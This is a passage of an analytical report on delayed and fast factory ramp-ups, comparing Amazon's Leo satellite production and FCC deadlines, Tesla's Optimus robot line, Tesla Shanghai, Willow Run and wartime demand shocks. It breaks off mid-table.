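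Vulcan finally flew for Amazon on November 15 and failed about ten minutes after liftoff. All 40 satellites were lost on the first of 38 Vulcan launches that Amazon had bought, according to Inquisitr's *ULA's Vulcan rocket fails to reach orbit, losing 40 Amazon Leo satellites* (2026). Kirkland could replace the satellites in about a week and a half at the rate reported in October, so the time without the rocket matters more than the lost satellites. Popa's *‘Today, we did not meet that standard’* (2026) reports that Blue Origin, which makes Vulcan's main engines, was helping with the investigation. New Glenn uses the same main engine, so an engine fault could ground both rockets.

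Nine days later, an Ariane 6 carried up 36 more satellites, which took the network past 400 (Jewett, 2026, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*). With the earlier 396, that makes 432, though only 428 may still be in orbit, because Nexithon Technologies counts four of the 396 as having been brought down.

Amazon has to launch about 2,800 more satellites, or 20 a week, to finish the network by July 2029. It has averaged about five a week since April 2025. At 40 satellites per rocket, 20 a week means a launch every two weeks for more than two and a half years. The remaining Vulcan and New Glenn launches in Amazon's original contracts could carry about 2,600 satellites at their initial loads, so Amazon can hardly meet the deadline unless both rockets fly regularly.

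### What the FCC decided

News reports described the FCC's decision of June 5, 2026, in different ways. Payload's headline says the agency gave Amazon "more time", and Rivera calls the decision both a waiver and an extension. The order itself, the FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), grants a limited waiver and doesn't rule on the extension. Its main terms are:

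- Amazon keeps permission to launch the rest of the network. Under the normal rule, the FCC would have capped it at the number of satellites operating on July 30, 2026.
- The deadline for all 3,232 satellites is still July 30, 2029. If Amazon misses it, the cap applies to whatever is operating that day.
- Amazon forfeits the bond it had posted as a guarantee that it would meet the halfway deadline.
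- Satellites launched after July 30, 2026, temporarily lose their priority over networks licensed in later rounds. During that time, Amazon also has to coordinate them with the other networks licensed in its own rounds, or avoid interfering with those networks.

Priority returns on March 30, 2028, or earlier if Amazon gets half the network operating. It can also return on October 30, 2027, if Amazon certifies that it has built enough satellites to reach the halfway mark and bought enough launches to carry them.

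Amazon got no extra time to finish the whole network. The FCC said that moving the halfway deadline to July 2028 would have left only a year before the final deadline, so there was little point in reviewing Amazon's progress twice.

Before June, a satellite with no rocket mostly added storage costs, but under the October 2027 condition each finished satellite brought Amazon closer to recovering its priority five months early, whether or not it flew. Stanciuc presents the 1,000 finished satellites as Amazon's case for restoring priority early, but the order requires 1,616. At 27 a week from October 8, Kirkland would reach that number around mid-March 2027, or about two weeks later if it also has to replace the 40 lost on Vulcan.

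### Was the factory slow or waiting?

Amazon doesn't publish weekly output, but anyone can estimate it from the satellites launched and the stock of finished ones. Over any period,

$$B = L + (S_1 - S_0)$$

where $B$ is the number built, $L$ the number launched, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ the stocks waiting at the start and end.

Between mid-March and October 8, 2026, Amazon launched 184 satellites, and its stock of unlaunched satellites grew from at least 200 to about 600. It therefore built at most about 590 in just under 30 weeks, or about 20 a week. If the March stock was 300, the average was about 16 a week. The plant reportedly built 27 a week in October, 90% of its stated capacity, but it averaged at most two-thirds of that capacity over the seven months.

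A figure like this could mean that the factory couldn't build faster or that there was no reason to, or outsiders may not be able to tell which. Each of these readings fits a different part of Amazon's record.

Until spring 2025 the factory probably couldn't build faster. It had booked flights on a proven rocket and took six months to fill one.

For the rest of 2025, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon had too few satellites to fill its rockets or ULA couldn't prepare the rockets any faster. All seven launches that year used Atlas V or Falcon 9, and Amazon still had Atlas Vs left at the end of the year. Either problem would produce the same launch count, and Amazon published no figure for finished satellites that year.

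Amazon had little reason to build satellites faster in 2026, at least until the FCC's order. Its stock of finished satellites roughly tripled in seven months, even after it had lowered its production targets, which is hard to explain if the factory was the slowest step. The growing stock is much better evidence than Amazon's own explanation, because a company asking a regulator for leniency would rather blame its suppliers than itself.

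But a lack of rockets explains only part of the missed deadline. Amazon built its 1,000th satellite ten weeks after July 30, so with the same production it would have missed the 1,616 target even with unlimited rockets. It was 1,220 satellites short that day, and more than half of those had not yet been built. Amazon chose not to build some of them because it had no way to launch them, but it hasn't disclosed when it slowed the plant or by how much, so we can't tell how many.

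Other evidence could separate a factory that is struggling from one that is waiting:

| Evidence | Factory can't build faster | Factory has no reason to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished units | few, and rockets wait for them | many, and the stock grows |
| Unfinished units | pile up in front of one step | few, because managers start fewer |
| Labour | overtime and extra shifts | shorter hours or transfers to other work |
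| Parts | shortages stop the line | the company delays or cuts orders |
| Output after launches speed up | stays about the same | rises within weeks |

The last row would be the most convincing, but it may not be observable at Kirkland for a long time. Amazon has about 600 satellites in stock, enough to launch 20 a week for 30 weeks without building more. The plant only has to average about 16 a week from October 2026 to complete the network by July 2029. Amazon may therefore never need the full 30 a week for this generation, so the claim could remain untested.

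Amazon calls its stored satellites "flight-ready", and the ones it has launched are some evidence for that, but a fault discovered in orbit could send hundreds of those still in storage back for repair. The risk is more than theoretical, because Amazon re-engineered the satellites after the prototype flight. As with concurrency on the F-35, the repair bill would grow with every unit built before the fault appeared.

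### A larger factory in Seattle

Amazon is adding capacity anyway. On December 2, 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a plant at the Port of Seattle that will "more than triple" its satellite production capacity, mainly for later generations. The 700,000-square-foot building should be ready for production by 2028, according to Urbanize Seattle's *Amazon Leo Leases 700,000 SF South Seattle Facility for Satellite Manufacturing* (2026). In its announcement, Amazon also said it had already built more than a third of its first generation. A third is 1,077 satellites, so the existing plant must have built at least 78 in the eight weeks since its 1,000th, or at least about ten a week. Amazon's statement is equally consistent with a rate of 27 a week.

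The next day Amazon (2026) announced 120 more New Glenn launches, starting in 2029, to carry over 5,000 satellites. If both projects run to schedule, the factory will be ready about a year before the first of those flights. At three times Kirkland's stated capacity, the factories would build 90 satellites a week. The new contract averages about 42 satellites per launch, so Amazon would need more than two such launches a week to keep up.

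## Tesla's Optimus robot line, 2025–2026

Tesla, like Amazon, is building a much larger second factory before the first has come near its stated capacity. Both Tesla factories are for Optimus, a humanoid robot weighing about 70 kilograms. Tesla wants it to do any physical job on request, and many projections of AI-run industry assume that companies will make such robots by the million. In Fremont, Tesla has installed most of a line meant to build a million robots a year. It began production there in the second half of 2026, so the ramp is only a few months old and any judgement of it is provisional.

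### Targets and results

Musk initially planned "low production" of Optimus in 2025 for Tesla's own factories and "hopefully" high production in 2026 for other companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). The table lists the dated targets that followed. The October 2025 targets come from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and the January 2025 and April 2026 targets come from Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026).

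| Date of promise | Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | about 10,000 robots in 2025 | missed |
| October 2025 | unveil version 3 in February or March 2026 | postponed in April to about mid-2026 |
| October 2025 | a line for a million a year by the end of 2026 | most equipment installed by October |
| April 2026 | start production at Fremont in late July or August | started by October 21 |
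| April 2026 | start production at a second plant, in Texas, around summer 2027 | plant under construction |
| September 2026 (reported internal aim) | over 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | several hundred a week in August |
| October 2026 | a million a year in "a year, maybe longer" | not yet due |
| October 2026 | first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027 | not yet due |
| December 2026 | large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 | not yet due |

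Tesla has not published how many Optimus robots it built in 2025. According to a news report, it was building a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026. If Tesla had built 40 a week throughout 2025, it would have made about 2,100, a shortfall ratio of 0.2. The real figure was probably much lower. In January 2026, Musk admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

Musk's targets have become less specific as the line has come closer to running. In April 2026 he declined to give a production figure for the year. On December 4, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported his latest target, which repeats the window he gave in October. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) pointed out that he did not say how many robots Tesla would build. Meanwhile, the date for supplying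 other companies has moved from 2026 to about the end of 2027.

### Converting the Model S and X line

In January 2026 Tesla decided to stop building the Model S and Model X and use their space for Optimus. Musk gave the company four months from the end of production of the cars in early May to dismantle the line, install a new one with its wiring and test equipment, and switch it on. He doubted that any other company had done this so fast. Tesla moved the line's workers and engineers to Optimus, along with dozens more from the Model Y.

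By its July report, Tesla had removed the old lines and was installing the new ones. On October 21 Musk said that early production had begun and that the "vast majority" of the line was in place (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The conversion therefore took at most five and a half months, and the first unit was at most about seven weeks late.

That is fast, and Tesla also met its October 2025 date for starting production. But installed equipment doesn't always run at the intended rate, as Tesla found with the Model 3's battery module line.

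Tesla's third-quarter update lists the Fremont line as "Early Ramp" and leaves its capacity blank, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Tesla does list expected capacity for battery plants in early ramp, so it could have listed a million robots on the same basis. It may have left the figure out because it doesn't yet know how many robots the line will be able to make, since Tesla warned in the update that the design and production methods could still change.

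### Several hundred robots a week

The only published weekly figures come from a report by the news site The Information, summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Output rose from a few dozen robots a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for a continuous automated line that could make over 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000.

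Tesla's own statements are compatible with the report but don't confirm it. In July the company expected to start production "soon", which fits the report if Tesla doesn't count small test batches as production. The Fremont line was still under construction then, so the earlier robots probably came from a pilot line. The August figure fits Musk's promise of a start in late July or August. But the managers' aim suggests that the August robots didn't come from a continuous automated line, and people may have done much of the assembly.

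Several hundred a week could also be a brief peak. At 300 to 500 a week from the start of August, Tesla would have had 3,500 to 5,800 new robots by the October call, yet on that call Musk still described a large fleet of practising robots as a plan. If Tesla sustained the August rate, it would make 6,600 to 11,000 robots by the end of December and reach the 10,000 promised for 2025 about a year late.

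Relative to its target, Optimus is not behind the Model 3. A rate of 300 to 500 robots a week is about 2% of the Optimus target, while the Model 3 averaged 0.4% of its target in its first quarter and 4% in its second.

### Ten thousand new parts

Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and none had been mass-produced before. For its cars, Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that already made them. Musk said on the July results call that for Optimus "there is no supply chain" (Tesla, 2026). Tesla has had to make the parts itself or find suppliers willing to set up new production. Its partners are investing in memory chips, flexible circuit boards and small moulded metal parts for the robot.

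Some of these suppliers couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes, according to the report that Lambert summarised, and workers found misaligned parts on the assembly line. If each of the 10,000 parts has a 99.9% chance of being available and usable in a given week, an average of ten will be missing or unusable each week, and only about one week in 22,000 will have no shortage. If the chance is 99.99%, 37% of weeks will have no shortage. The example exaggerates the problem, because a stock of parts covers short gaps and many of the 10,000 are probably simple pieces that Tesla can replace quickly. But it shows why Musk would not predict output for 2026.

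Tesla is also changing parts during the ramp. It plans to put a new AI chip, the AI5, in Optimus from about April 2027. Musk expects a shortage of AI chips to later limit how many robots Tesla can build, unless it gets chips from Terafab, a planned chip factory.

### Robots that Tesla can build but not yet use

A robot can pass every factory test and still break or fail at its job. On the October call, Musk said Tesla had to solve problems with the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability before it could supply customers. Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that every humanoid robot company has the same trouble with hands, durability and AI.

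The hands make Optimus harder to build and to use. Fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. A Tesla engineer said that the robot's custom gears were not yet reliable enough. Musk said that the robot must not wear out after a month of use, though he gave the month as an example, not a measured lifetime. The number of working robots settles at weekly output multiplied by the number of weeks each one lasts. At 20,000 a week, the working fleet would be 87,000 if robots lasted a month and 3.1 million if they lasted three years.

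Making replacement hands would also take capacity from new robots. If 10,000 robots each needed a new pair every month, Tesla would have to make about 4,600 spare hands a week, more than twice the 2,000 needed to build 1,000 new robots a week.

Demand for Optimus depends largely on its software, which barely affects how fast Tesla can assemble the robots. Musk wants a robot that can do an unfamiliar task from a description or a video. In September, the robots in Tesla's factories did specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars but has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. They will learn from their own successes and failures, after earlier training on videos and on the movements of factory workers.

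The Academy gives Tesla a reason to build robots that it can't yet sell. Building 20,000 of them at 500 a week would take 40 weeks. Once the Academy has enough robots, low output could mean either that the line is struggling or that Tesla is waiting for better software. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which, as they did with Amazon's satellites.

The version on the line in September was not the one Tesla plans to sell, which has to meet stricter durability standards. This is concurrency, as with the F-35, but it is cheap on a small scale because Tesla can scrap a few thousand of its own training robots, whereas the Pentagon had to retrofit fighters it needed. The equipment is a bigger gamble. Tesla installed most of a line meant to build a million robots a year while engineers were still changing the hand, even though Musk had argued in 2018 for more design work before buying equipment.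 He defended this kind of choice in July, saying Tesla would accept some wasted capital spending to finish sooner.

### Musk's rule about new parts and steps

In January 2026 Musk wrote that the speed of a ramp is "inversely proportionate to how many new parts and steps there are". Almost everything in Optimus was new, he added, so early production would be "agonizingly slow" and later production "insanely fast". If $N$ is the number of new parts and steps, $T$ the time from the start of production to the full rate, and $c$ a constant, his rule is

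$$T = cN$$

Tesla hasn't published $N$ for any product, so the rule can only give comparisons. The Model 3 took 21 months from the start of production to the beginning of its first full quarter above 5,000 a week. If the Optimus ramp began in September 2026, the rule gives these dates:

| New parts and steps, compared with the Model 3 | Start of sustained full rate |
| --- | --- |
| 40% fewer | October 2027 |
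| the same number | June 2028 |
| 50% more | spring 2029 |
| twice as many | March 2030 |

Musk's forecast of "a year, maybe longer" fits his own rule only if Optimus has far fewer new parts and steps than the Model 3, or if a single week at the full rate counts as reaching it. In July he said Optimus was the hardest product to scale that Tesla had ever made, because everything in it was new. By his rule, Tesla should reach the full rate well after 2027.

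The rule itself may be too pessimistic. It makes sense if engineers fix problems one after another, because twice as many problems then take twice as long. But Musk's remark about the unluckiest of the 10,000 parts describes engineers working on all of them at once. If the time to get each part ready varies randomly around an average of $\tau$, following an exponential distribution, the expected wait for the last part is about

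$$T = \tau(\ln N + 0.58)$$

Doubling $N$ from 5,000 to 10,000 then lengthens the wait by only 8%. Real ramps fall between the two formulas. Suppliers can improve thousands of parts at once, but some faults appear only when the line runs faster, as in the Model 3 ramp. Neither formula includes the time needed to make the robot durable or its software general.

### What would count as on time in 2027

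Tesla would have to average about 20,000 robots a week, or a million a year, in the fourth quarter of 2027 to match the fastest reading of Musk's October forecast. If output followed an S-curve that started the year at 1,000 a week and reached 90% of the full rate by the beginning of October, Tesla would build about 590,000 robots in 2027, 340,000 of them before the fourth quarter.

Those numbers don't fit Tesla's other plans. It expects to deliver the first robots to outside customers around the end of 2027 and needs at most 20,000 for the Academy. If it built that many, it would have to store hundreds of thousands of robots, or find work for them in its own factories, before it had finished the design. More likely, Tesla will hold output down until the robots are good enough, and "large-scale production" in late 2027 will mean that output is starting to rise quickly.

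Musk hasn't defined "large-scale", so any threshold is a matter of judgement. A quarter of the full rate seems generous to Tesla.

| Average in the fourth quarter of 2027 | Robots built that quarter | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 a week | 260,000 | on time for a million a year |
| 5,000 a week | 65,000 | on time for large-scale production, late for a million a year |
| 1,000 a week | 13,000 | late, and only at the rate that managers wanted by the end of 2026 |

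Tesla plans to start customer deliveries with robots for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. A separate test for these deliveries is whether outside companies have robots doing such work by the end of 2027 without Tesla staff supervising them. Handing over a few robots for demonstrations would meet the date but wouldn't show that Tesla had solved the problems with the hands and software.

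The first useful check will come in April 2027, when Tesla reports its first-quarter results. If managers met their reported aim for the end of 2026 and the line kept running at that rate, Tesla will have built at least 13,000 robots that quarter.

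## Factories that reached volume quickly

Tesla built about four times as many Model 3s in its first nine months at Shanghai as in its first nine at Fremont. In the Second World War, Ford took three years to turn farmland at Willow Run, Michigan, into a plant that finished a bomber every working hour. Despite this fast growth, both companies fell behind expectations at these plants.

### Tesla Shanghai

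In July 2018, just after the week-long production surge at Fremont, Tesla (2018) announced a plant in Shanghai with an initial capacity of roughly 250,000 vehicles a year.

| Date | Months since groundbreaking | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2019 | 0 | Tesla breaks ground |
| October 2019 | 9 | trial production of complete cars under way |
| End of 2019 | 12 | just under 1,000 saleable cars built in total |
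| May 2020 | 16 | 11,501 cars in the month, or 2,600 a week |
| October 2020 | 21 | 22,929 cars in the month, or 5,200 a week |

The May figure comes from Vincent Y's *Tesla Sold 11,095 Units of The Giga Shanghai Made Model 3*, and the October figure from Tesmanian's *Tesla Giga Shanghai Amps Up Model 3 Production to 22,929 in October* (2020).

Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives the construction time for the Shanghai Gigafactory as ten months. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. They estimate that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's later Shanghai Megafactory, a nearby plant that makes large batteries for power grids, produced its first product nine months after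 construction began, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

The first production rates announced for the plant were sustained only briefly, at best. At the end of December 2019, the plant's manufacturing director said it was making more than 1,000 cars a week (Fortune, 2019). Days later, Tesla (2020) reported that the plant had made just under 1,000 saleable cars in total. The plant can't have kept up 1,000 a week for even one full week, unless the director was counting cars that Tesla couldn't sell. Tesla also said it had shown that the plant could run at over 3,000 a week, but that rate excluded battery packs, which the plant had only begun to make in late December.

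By then Tesla listed the plant's installed capacity as 150,000 cars a year, or about 2,900 a week. Tesla doesn't publish output by plant, so outsiders must estimate when it sustained that rate. InsideEVs' *Tesla Giga Shanghai Production Capacity To Hit 550,000 In 2021* puts total production by the end of June 2020 at about 50,000 cars. For all of 2020, Tesmanian's *Giga Shanghai* (2021) counts 139,925 cars registered in China and 7,000 built for export. If the stock of unsold cars didn't change much, Tesla built about 49,000 cars in the first half of the year and 98,000 in the second.

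If the plant kept up its October pace for the rest of the fourth quarter of 2020, it built about 68,000 cars in that quarter and only 30,000 in the third. In that case, the fourth quarter was the first in which it sustained a rate of 150,000 cars a year, and it also sustained the originally planned rate of 250,000. That was about 12 months after trial production began, compared with 21 months for the Model 3 at Fremont.

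Tesla's Shanghai plant could probably have reached volume sooner. Tesla sold 14,954 Shanghai-built cars in June 2020, or about 3,500 a week, according to Reuters (2020). Bloomberg's *A key indicator of Tesla’s China business fell 24% last month* (2020) reported that registrations then fell by 24% in July, although Tesla by then listed the plant's capacity as 200,000 cars a year. In October Tesla said it had cut its costs and the price of the car, and had added a third shift as a result. This suggests that demand, rather than the plant's capacity, limited output that summer.

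### Late against its first target

Musk first aimed for 3,000 cars a week in Shanghai by the end of 2019. In April 2019 he lowered this to "at least more than 1,000 cars a week, maybe 2,000", according to BNN Bloomberg (2019). If Tesla had met the original target, its first full quarter at 3,000 a week would have been the first quarter of 2020. It was probably the fourth instead, so the ramp delay was about nine months, compared with 15 for the original Model 3 ramp.

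The pandemic accounts for some of those nine months. The plant restarted on February 10 after an extended closure, and sales of its cars fell from 10,160 in March to 3,635 in April before recovering to 11,095 in May, according to *Tesla's Locally Made Model 3 China Sales Bounce Back in May* (Ding, 2020). But the closure can't explain why Tesla had built fewer than 1,000 saleable cars by the end of 2019.

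Musk was right about the larger target. In 2019 he expected the plant to reach 250,000 cars a year by 2020, while some analysts expected it only after 2021, according to The B1M (2019).

### What Tesla copied from Fremont

Tesla had already solved the Model 3's worst production problems in Nevada and Fremont when it ordered equipment for Shanghai. In April 2019 it called the Chinese line a "second-generation Model 3 line" and said it wanted a platform it could quickly replicate elsewhere and for other vehicles (Tesla, 2019). It expected the line to cost at least 50% less per unit of capacity than its American lines. By October it put the saving at about 65%.

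Tesla's Shanghai factory copied Fremont's Model 3 production but left out much of what had gone wrong there. Plans in Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) show two separate final assembly lines at Fremont, the troubled GA3 and the one in the tent. Shanghai has a single final assembly line, in the same building as stamping, welding and painting. Tesla credited its quick start in Shanghai to lessons from launching the Model 3 in the United States.

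Tesla's Shanghai plant also started with an existing supply chain. At first about 30% of the car came from China, according to Wikipedia's *Gigafactory Shanghai*, and the plant assembled parts and subassemblies shipped in from elsewhere. The local share was about 40% in early 2020, with a plan for 80% by the end of that year, according to 42HOW's *Tesla Q2 2020 Financial Report* (2020). It was 86% by the end of 2021, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *Shanghai gigafactory boosts Tesla's global delivery speed* (2022). Tesla could therefore start with suppliers whose parts already worked and replace them one at a time. If a new Chinese supplier was late, Tesla could in principle keep importing the part.

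The battery pack, which had also held up the original ramp, was the last major step to get up to speed. In January 2020 Tesla said it was still gradually increasing local pack production while the rest of the process was running as expected. Copying a line doesn't remove its bottleneck but can make it much easier to predict.

A second test came in 2020, when Tesla began building the Model Y, a close relative of the Model 3, at Fremont. Tesla's *Q2 2020 Update* (2020) reports that the line reached its installed capacity after about four months of operation, while the first Model 3 ramp took over nine months to reach the same weekly rate. These are probably burst rates, because Tesla was describing production at the end of the quarter. Still, both figures are Tesla's own for the same site, and the second ramp took less than half as long.

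Copying was easier in Shanghai than in Berlin. Tesla expected to deliver its first cars from Berlin in 2021 but did not get the final permit until March 2022. Berlin was also less of a copy, because Tesla planned to introduce a new battery structure and its own cells there, according to Tesla (2021). Shanghai has since come much closer to its stated capacity than Berlin has. It delivered 851,000 cars in 2025, according to Lin-gang Special Area (2026), or about 90% of the 950,000 that Tesla lists, despite weak sales that spring.

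### Willow Run

Ford agreed to build the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed and was already making. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, boasted that Ford would build one an hour. Established aircraft makers thought this was preposterous, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a collection of photographs and notes from The Henry Ford museum. Sorensen's team divided the aircraft into 11 major assemblies, then into 69 smaller ones, and used these to plan the order of construction.

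Ford broke ground at Willow Run in April 1941, and the first B-24 flew from the site 17 months later, in September 1942. By then the press was attacking Ford for taking too long, and critics called the plant "Willit Run?", according to Mac's Motor City Garage.

The main problem was that the government kept changing the design. This was concurrency, as on the F-35, and Ford's factory was unusually badly suited to it. Consolidated's way of building aircraft could absorb changes, but Ford's method depended on a fixed design, so each change meant slow and expensive work on the line. Ford had even replaced the industry's usual soft metal dies, the tools that shape sheet metal, with hard steel ones. These were more precise and lasted longer, but that helped only with parts that stayed the same.

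Ford also had to find tens of thousands of workers for a plant in the countryside. The government built a freeway to the plant in 1942 and housing for more than 15,000 people from 1943, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. Much of this housing was therefore built after the first bomber flew. The plant employed more than 42,000 people by the end of 1943.

Willow Run reached Sorensen's rate in April 1944. The Henry Ford reports that workers built 453 aircraft that month in 468 working hours, or about one every 62 minutes. Another of the museum's pages, *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*, dates an almost identical rate to March, while Towns and Nature (2020), a blog, counts 455 aircraft in 450 hours in April. These figures cover only the hours the plant was working. Averaged over the whole month of April, Ford built one bomber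 every 95 minutes.

Ford reached this rate three years after groundbreaking and 19 months after the first flight. People usually quote Sorensen's promise without a deadline, so we can't use it to measure a delay as we can for the Model 3. The plant was late by the standards of its critics, who wanted bombers in 1942 and 1943.

Even so, Ford's Willow Run plant was very successful, building 8,685 B-24s, nearly half of all those ever made. It shipped 1,893 of them, more than a fifth, as kits for Consolidated and Douglas to assemble in Texas and Oklahoma. If kits made up the same share of output in the record month, the plant completed about 350 bombers that month.

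The hourly rate doesn't seem to have lasted long. Ford finished its 6,000th B-24 in September 1944 and built the remaining 2,685 by the end of May 1945, an average of about 310 a month, or two-thirds of the peak. The air force needed fewer B-24s by then, so the decline is weak evidence of what the plant could have sustained.

At Willow Run, Ford built a proven aircraft design with a new production method, a new workforce and a new building, and the first two years were hard. Tesla copied both a car and the line that made it. The comparison is rough, because a wartime bomber's design changes far more than a car's, but it suggests that copying a product is much less valuable than copying a working line.

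### Epoch AI's table of demand shocks

Denain and Rivière looked at a different kind of evidence, the growth of whole industries after a sudden jump in demand. For six cases, they compare the annual growth multiplier before the shock with the one after it. A multiplier of 1.25 means that output grows 25% a year. If $g_0$ is the multiplier before and $g_1$ the one after, the acceleration $a$ and the new doubling time $T$ in months are

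$$a = \frac{g_1}{g_0}, \qquad T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln g_1}$$

The first two columns of figures below are from their table, and the other two follow from the formulas.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
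| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks accelerated growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". They don't list those cases, but the two kinds of tank, the fighters and the shells fall within that range. Synthetic rubber is far above it, and FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video feed, are below it.

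Leaving both out would be reasonable. The US rubber programme started from almost nothing, so a single new plant could multiply national output, and a chemical plant has little in common with an assembly line. The industry took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency.

The drone row is harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the report, Denain and Rivière estimate that world production of all drones doubles every 33 months, a multiplier of 1.29, close to the table's 1.32. The row may therefore mostly reflect a large civilian market that the war barely affected. Ukraine's own industry grew far faster. According to ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, it was making about 3,000 drones of all kinds at the start of the full-scale invasion, nearly all imported as whole systems. Denain and Rivière write that production of FPV drones later passed 2 million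 a year. If that took three years, output grew almost ninefold each year.

The acceleration is also easy to misread, because it depends on how fast the industry was already growing. It is 1.7 for both US tanks and artillery shells, but tank output doubled every six months and shell output every 16 months. Applying the range to a new product requires a reliable figure for its growth before the shock, which a new industry seldom has.

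All six are also cases in which governments at war succeeded in raising output. Including urgent programmes that failed to do so would lower the average. However, Denain and Rivière, who use the range to forecast robot output, point out that demand for capable robots could be much larger than any of these shocks.

### Fast growth behind schedule

An industry can grow this quickly while most of its factories are late. Suppose a government plans for output to grow by a factor $g$ each year, and every plant starts $d$ years late. Actual output is then

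$$Q(t) = g^{-d}\, Q_{\text{plan}}(t)$$

With the fighters' multiplier of 2.8 and a six-month delay, output is always 40% below the plan but still grows 2.8-fold a year. It keeps growing at that rate because the government pays for new plants regardless of how much the earlier ones have produced.

The EU promised Ukraine a million artillery shells by March 2024 and delivered only about half of them on time, although Western shell output was growing quickly. Similarly, American aircraft production grew rapidly while Willow Run, the country's most famous new aircraft plant, was still struggling.

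### What the fast cases share

Most of the fast ramps started with a design that already worked. Western armies have fired the same calibre of shell for decades, and Ukrainian workshops built drones largely from parts hobbyists could buy. At its Shanghai factory, Tesla went furthest by copying the process and the suppliers as well as the design.

All of these factories had strong demand, and the wartime ones sold to a government that could also take workers and materials from other industries. Strong demand isn't enough by itself, because the 787 and the F-35 had plenty of buyers and were still late.

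During the Second World War, car companies also saved time by converting existing factories to make military vehicles. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, compared with more than two years for a new one. Conversion shortens construction but may not shorten the ramp. Tesla's Fremont factory was a converted plant that General Motors and Toyota had run as NUMMI. Tesla matched NUMMI's best annual rate only in the last quarter of 2019, more than two years after the Model 3 ramp began.

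Simple products are easier to make in quantity because fewer parts can be missing. A shell has few parts, and workers can assemble an FPV drone at a bench without a purpose-built factory. Armies can also tolerate defects that airlines can't. An FPV drone usually flies only once, so a buyer may prefer ten drones, two of which fail, to seven that all work. At Willow Run, the air force accepted bombers that still needed changes and sent many to separate modification centres. This was travelled work, but the air force had planned for it and kept it off Ford's line.

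Shanghai had none of these last three advantages. The building was new, a car has thousands of parts, and customers expected their cars to work. Shanghai is therefore the best evidence that copying a line can shorten a ramp, although quick construction and local support also helped. Copying helps only from the second factory onwards, because someone first has to get the original line working.

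## What the delayed ramps have in common and where they differ

Only two of the seven late ramps, the Model 3 and the first 787 ramp, have values for all four measures. Each of the others is unfinished, was a restart of an existing line, or lacks a dated promise or published output.

| Ramp | Delay to first unit | Ramp delay | Shortfall ratio | Output lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 3 | none | 15 months | 0.66 (January 2018 to March 2019) | 109,000 cars |
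| 787, first ramp | 40 months | 51 months | 0.21 (May 2008 to March 2014) | 490 aircraft |
| 787, second ramp | does not apply | unfinished: ten a month slipped from 2025 or 2026 to 2027 | 0.8 (rate in October 2026) | unknown |
| F-35, against the 2021 schedule | does not apply | two years by deliveries, unknown by production | 0.85 (2023 to 2025) | 69 aircraft |
| OneWeb, Florida | about 18 months | probably never reached the rate | 0.36 (launches in 2021) | unknown |
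| Amazon, Kirkland | at least 4 months (first launch) | unknown, no dated promise | 0.25 (in orbit by July 30, 2026) | unknown |
| Optimus | at most 7 weeks (Fremont) | not yet due | at most about 0.2 (2025) | at least 7,900 robots in 2025 |

The ratios cover different periods, and the satellite ratios count launches, so a shortage of rockets lowers them too.

Tesla and Boeing fell behind at different stages. Tesla started Model 3 production on schedule, then took 21 months instead of the planned six to begin its first full quarter at 5,000 cars a week. Boeing built up 40 of its 51 months of delay before it delivered its first 787. It then took 31 months instead of the planned 20 to reach ten planes a month. Boeing had to solve many problems before its first delivery that Tesla met only afterwards, so an on-time first unit doesn't help much in predicting the rest of a ramp.

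### Six causes of delay

Most late ramps have several causes. In the table, the dominant cause is the one whose removal alone would probably have raised output the most.

| Cause | Where it dominated | Where it contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New process | Model 3 | first 787 ramp |
| Unfinished design | F-35 in 2023 and 2024, Amazon until spring 2025, probably Optimus | first 787 ramp, OneWeb |
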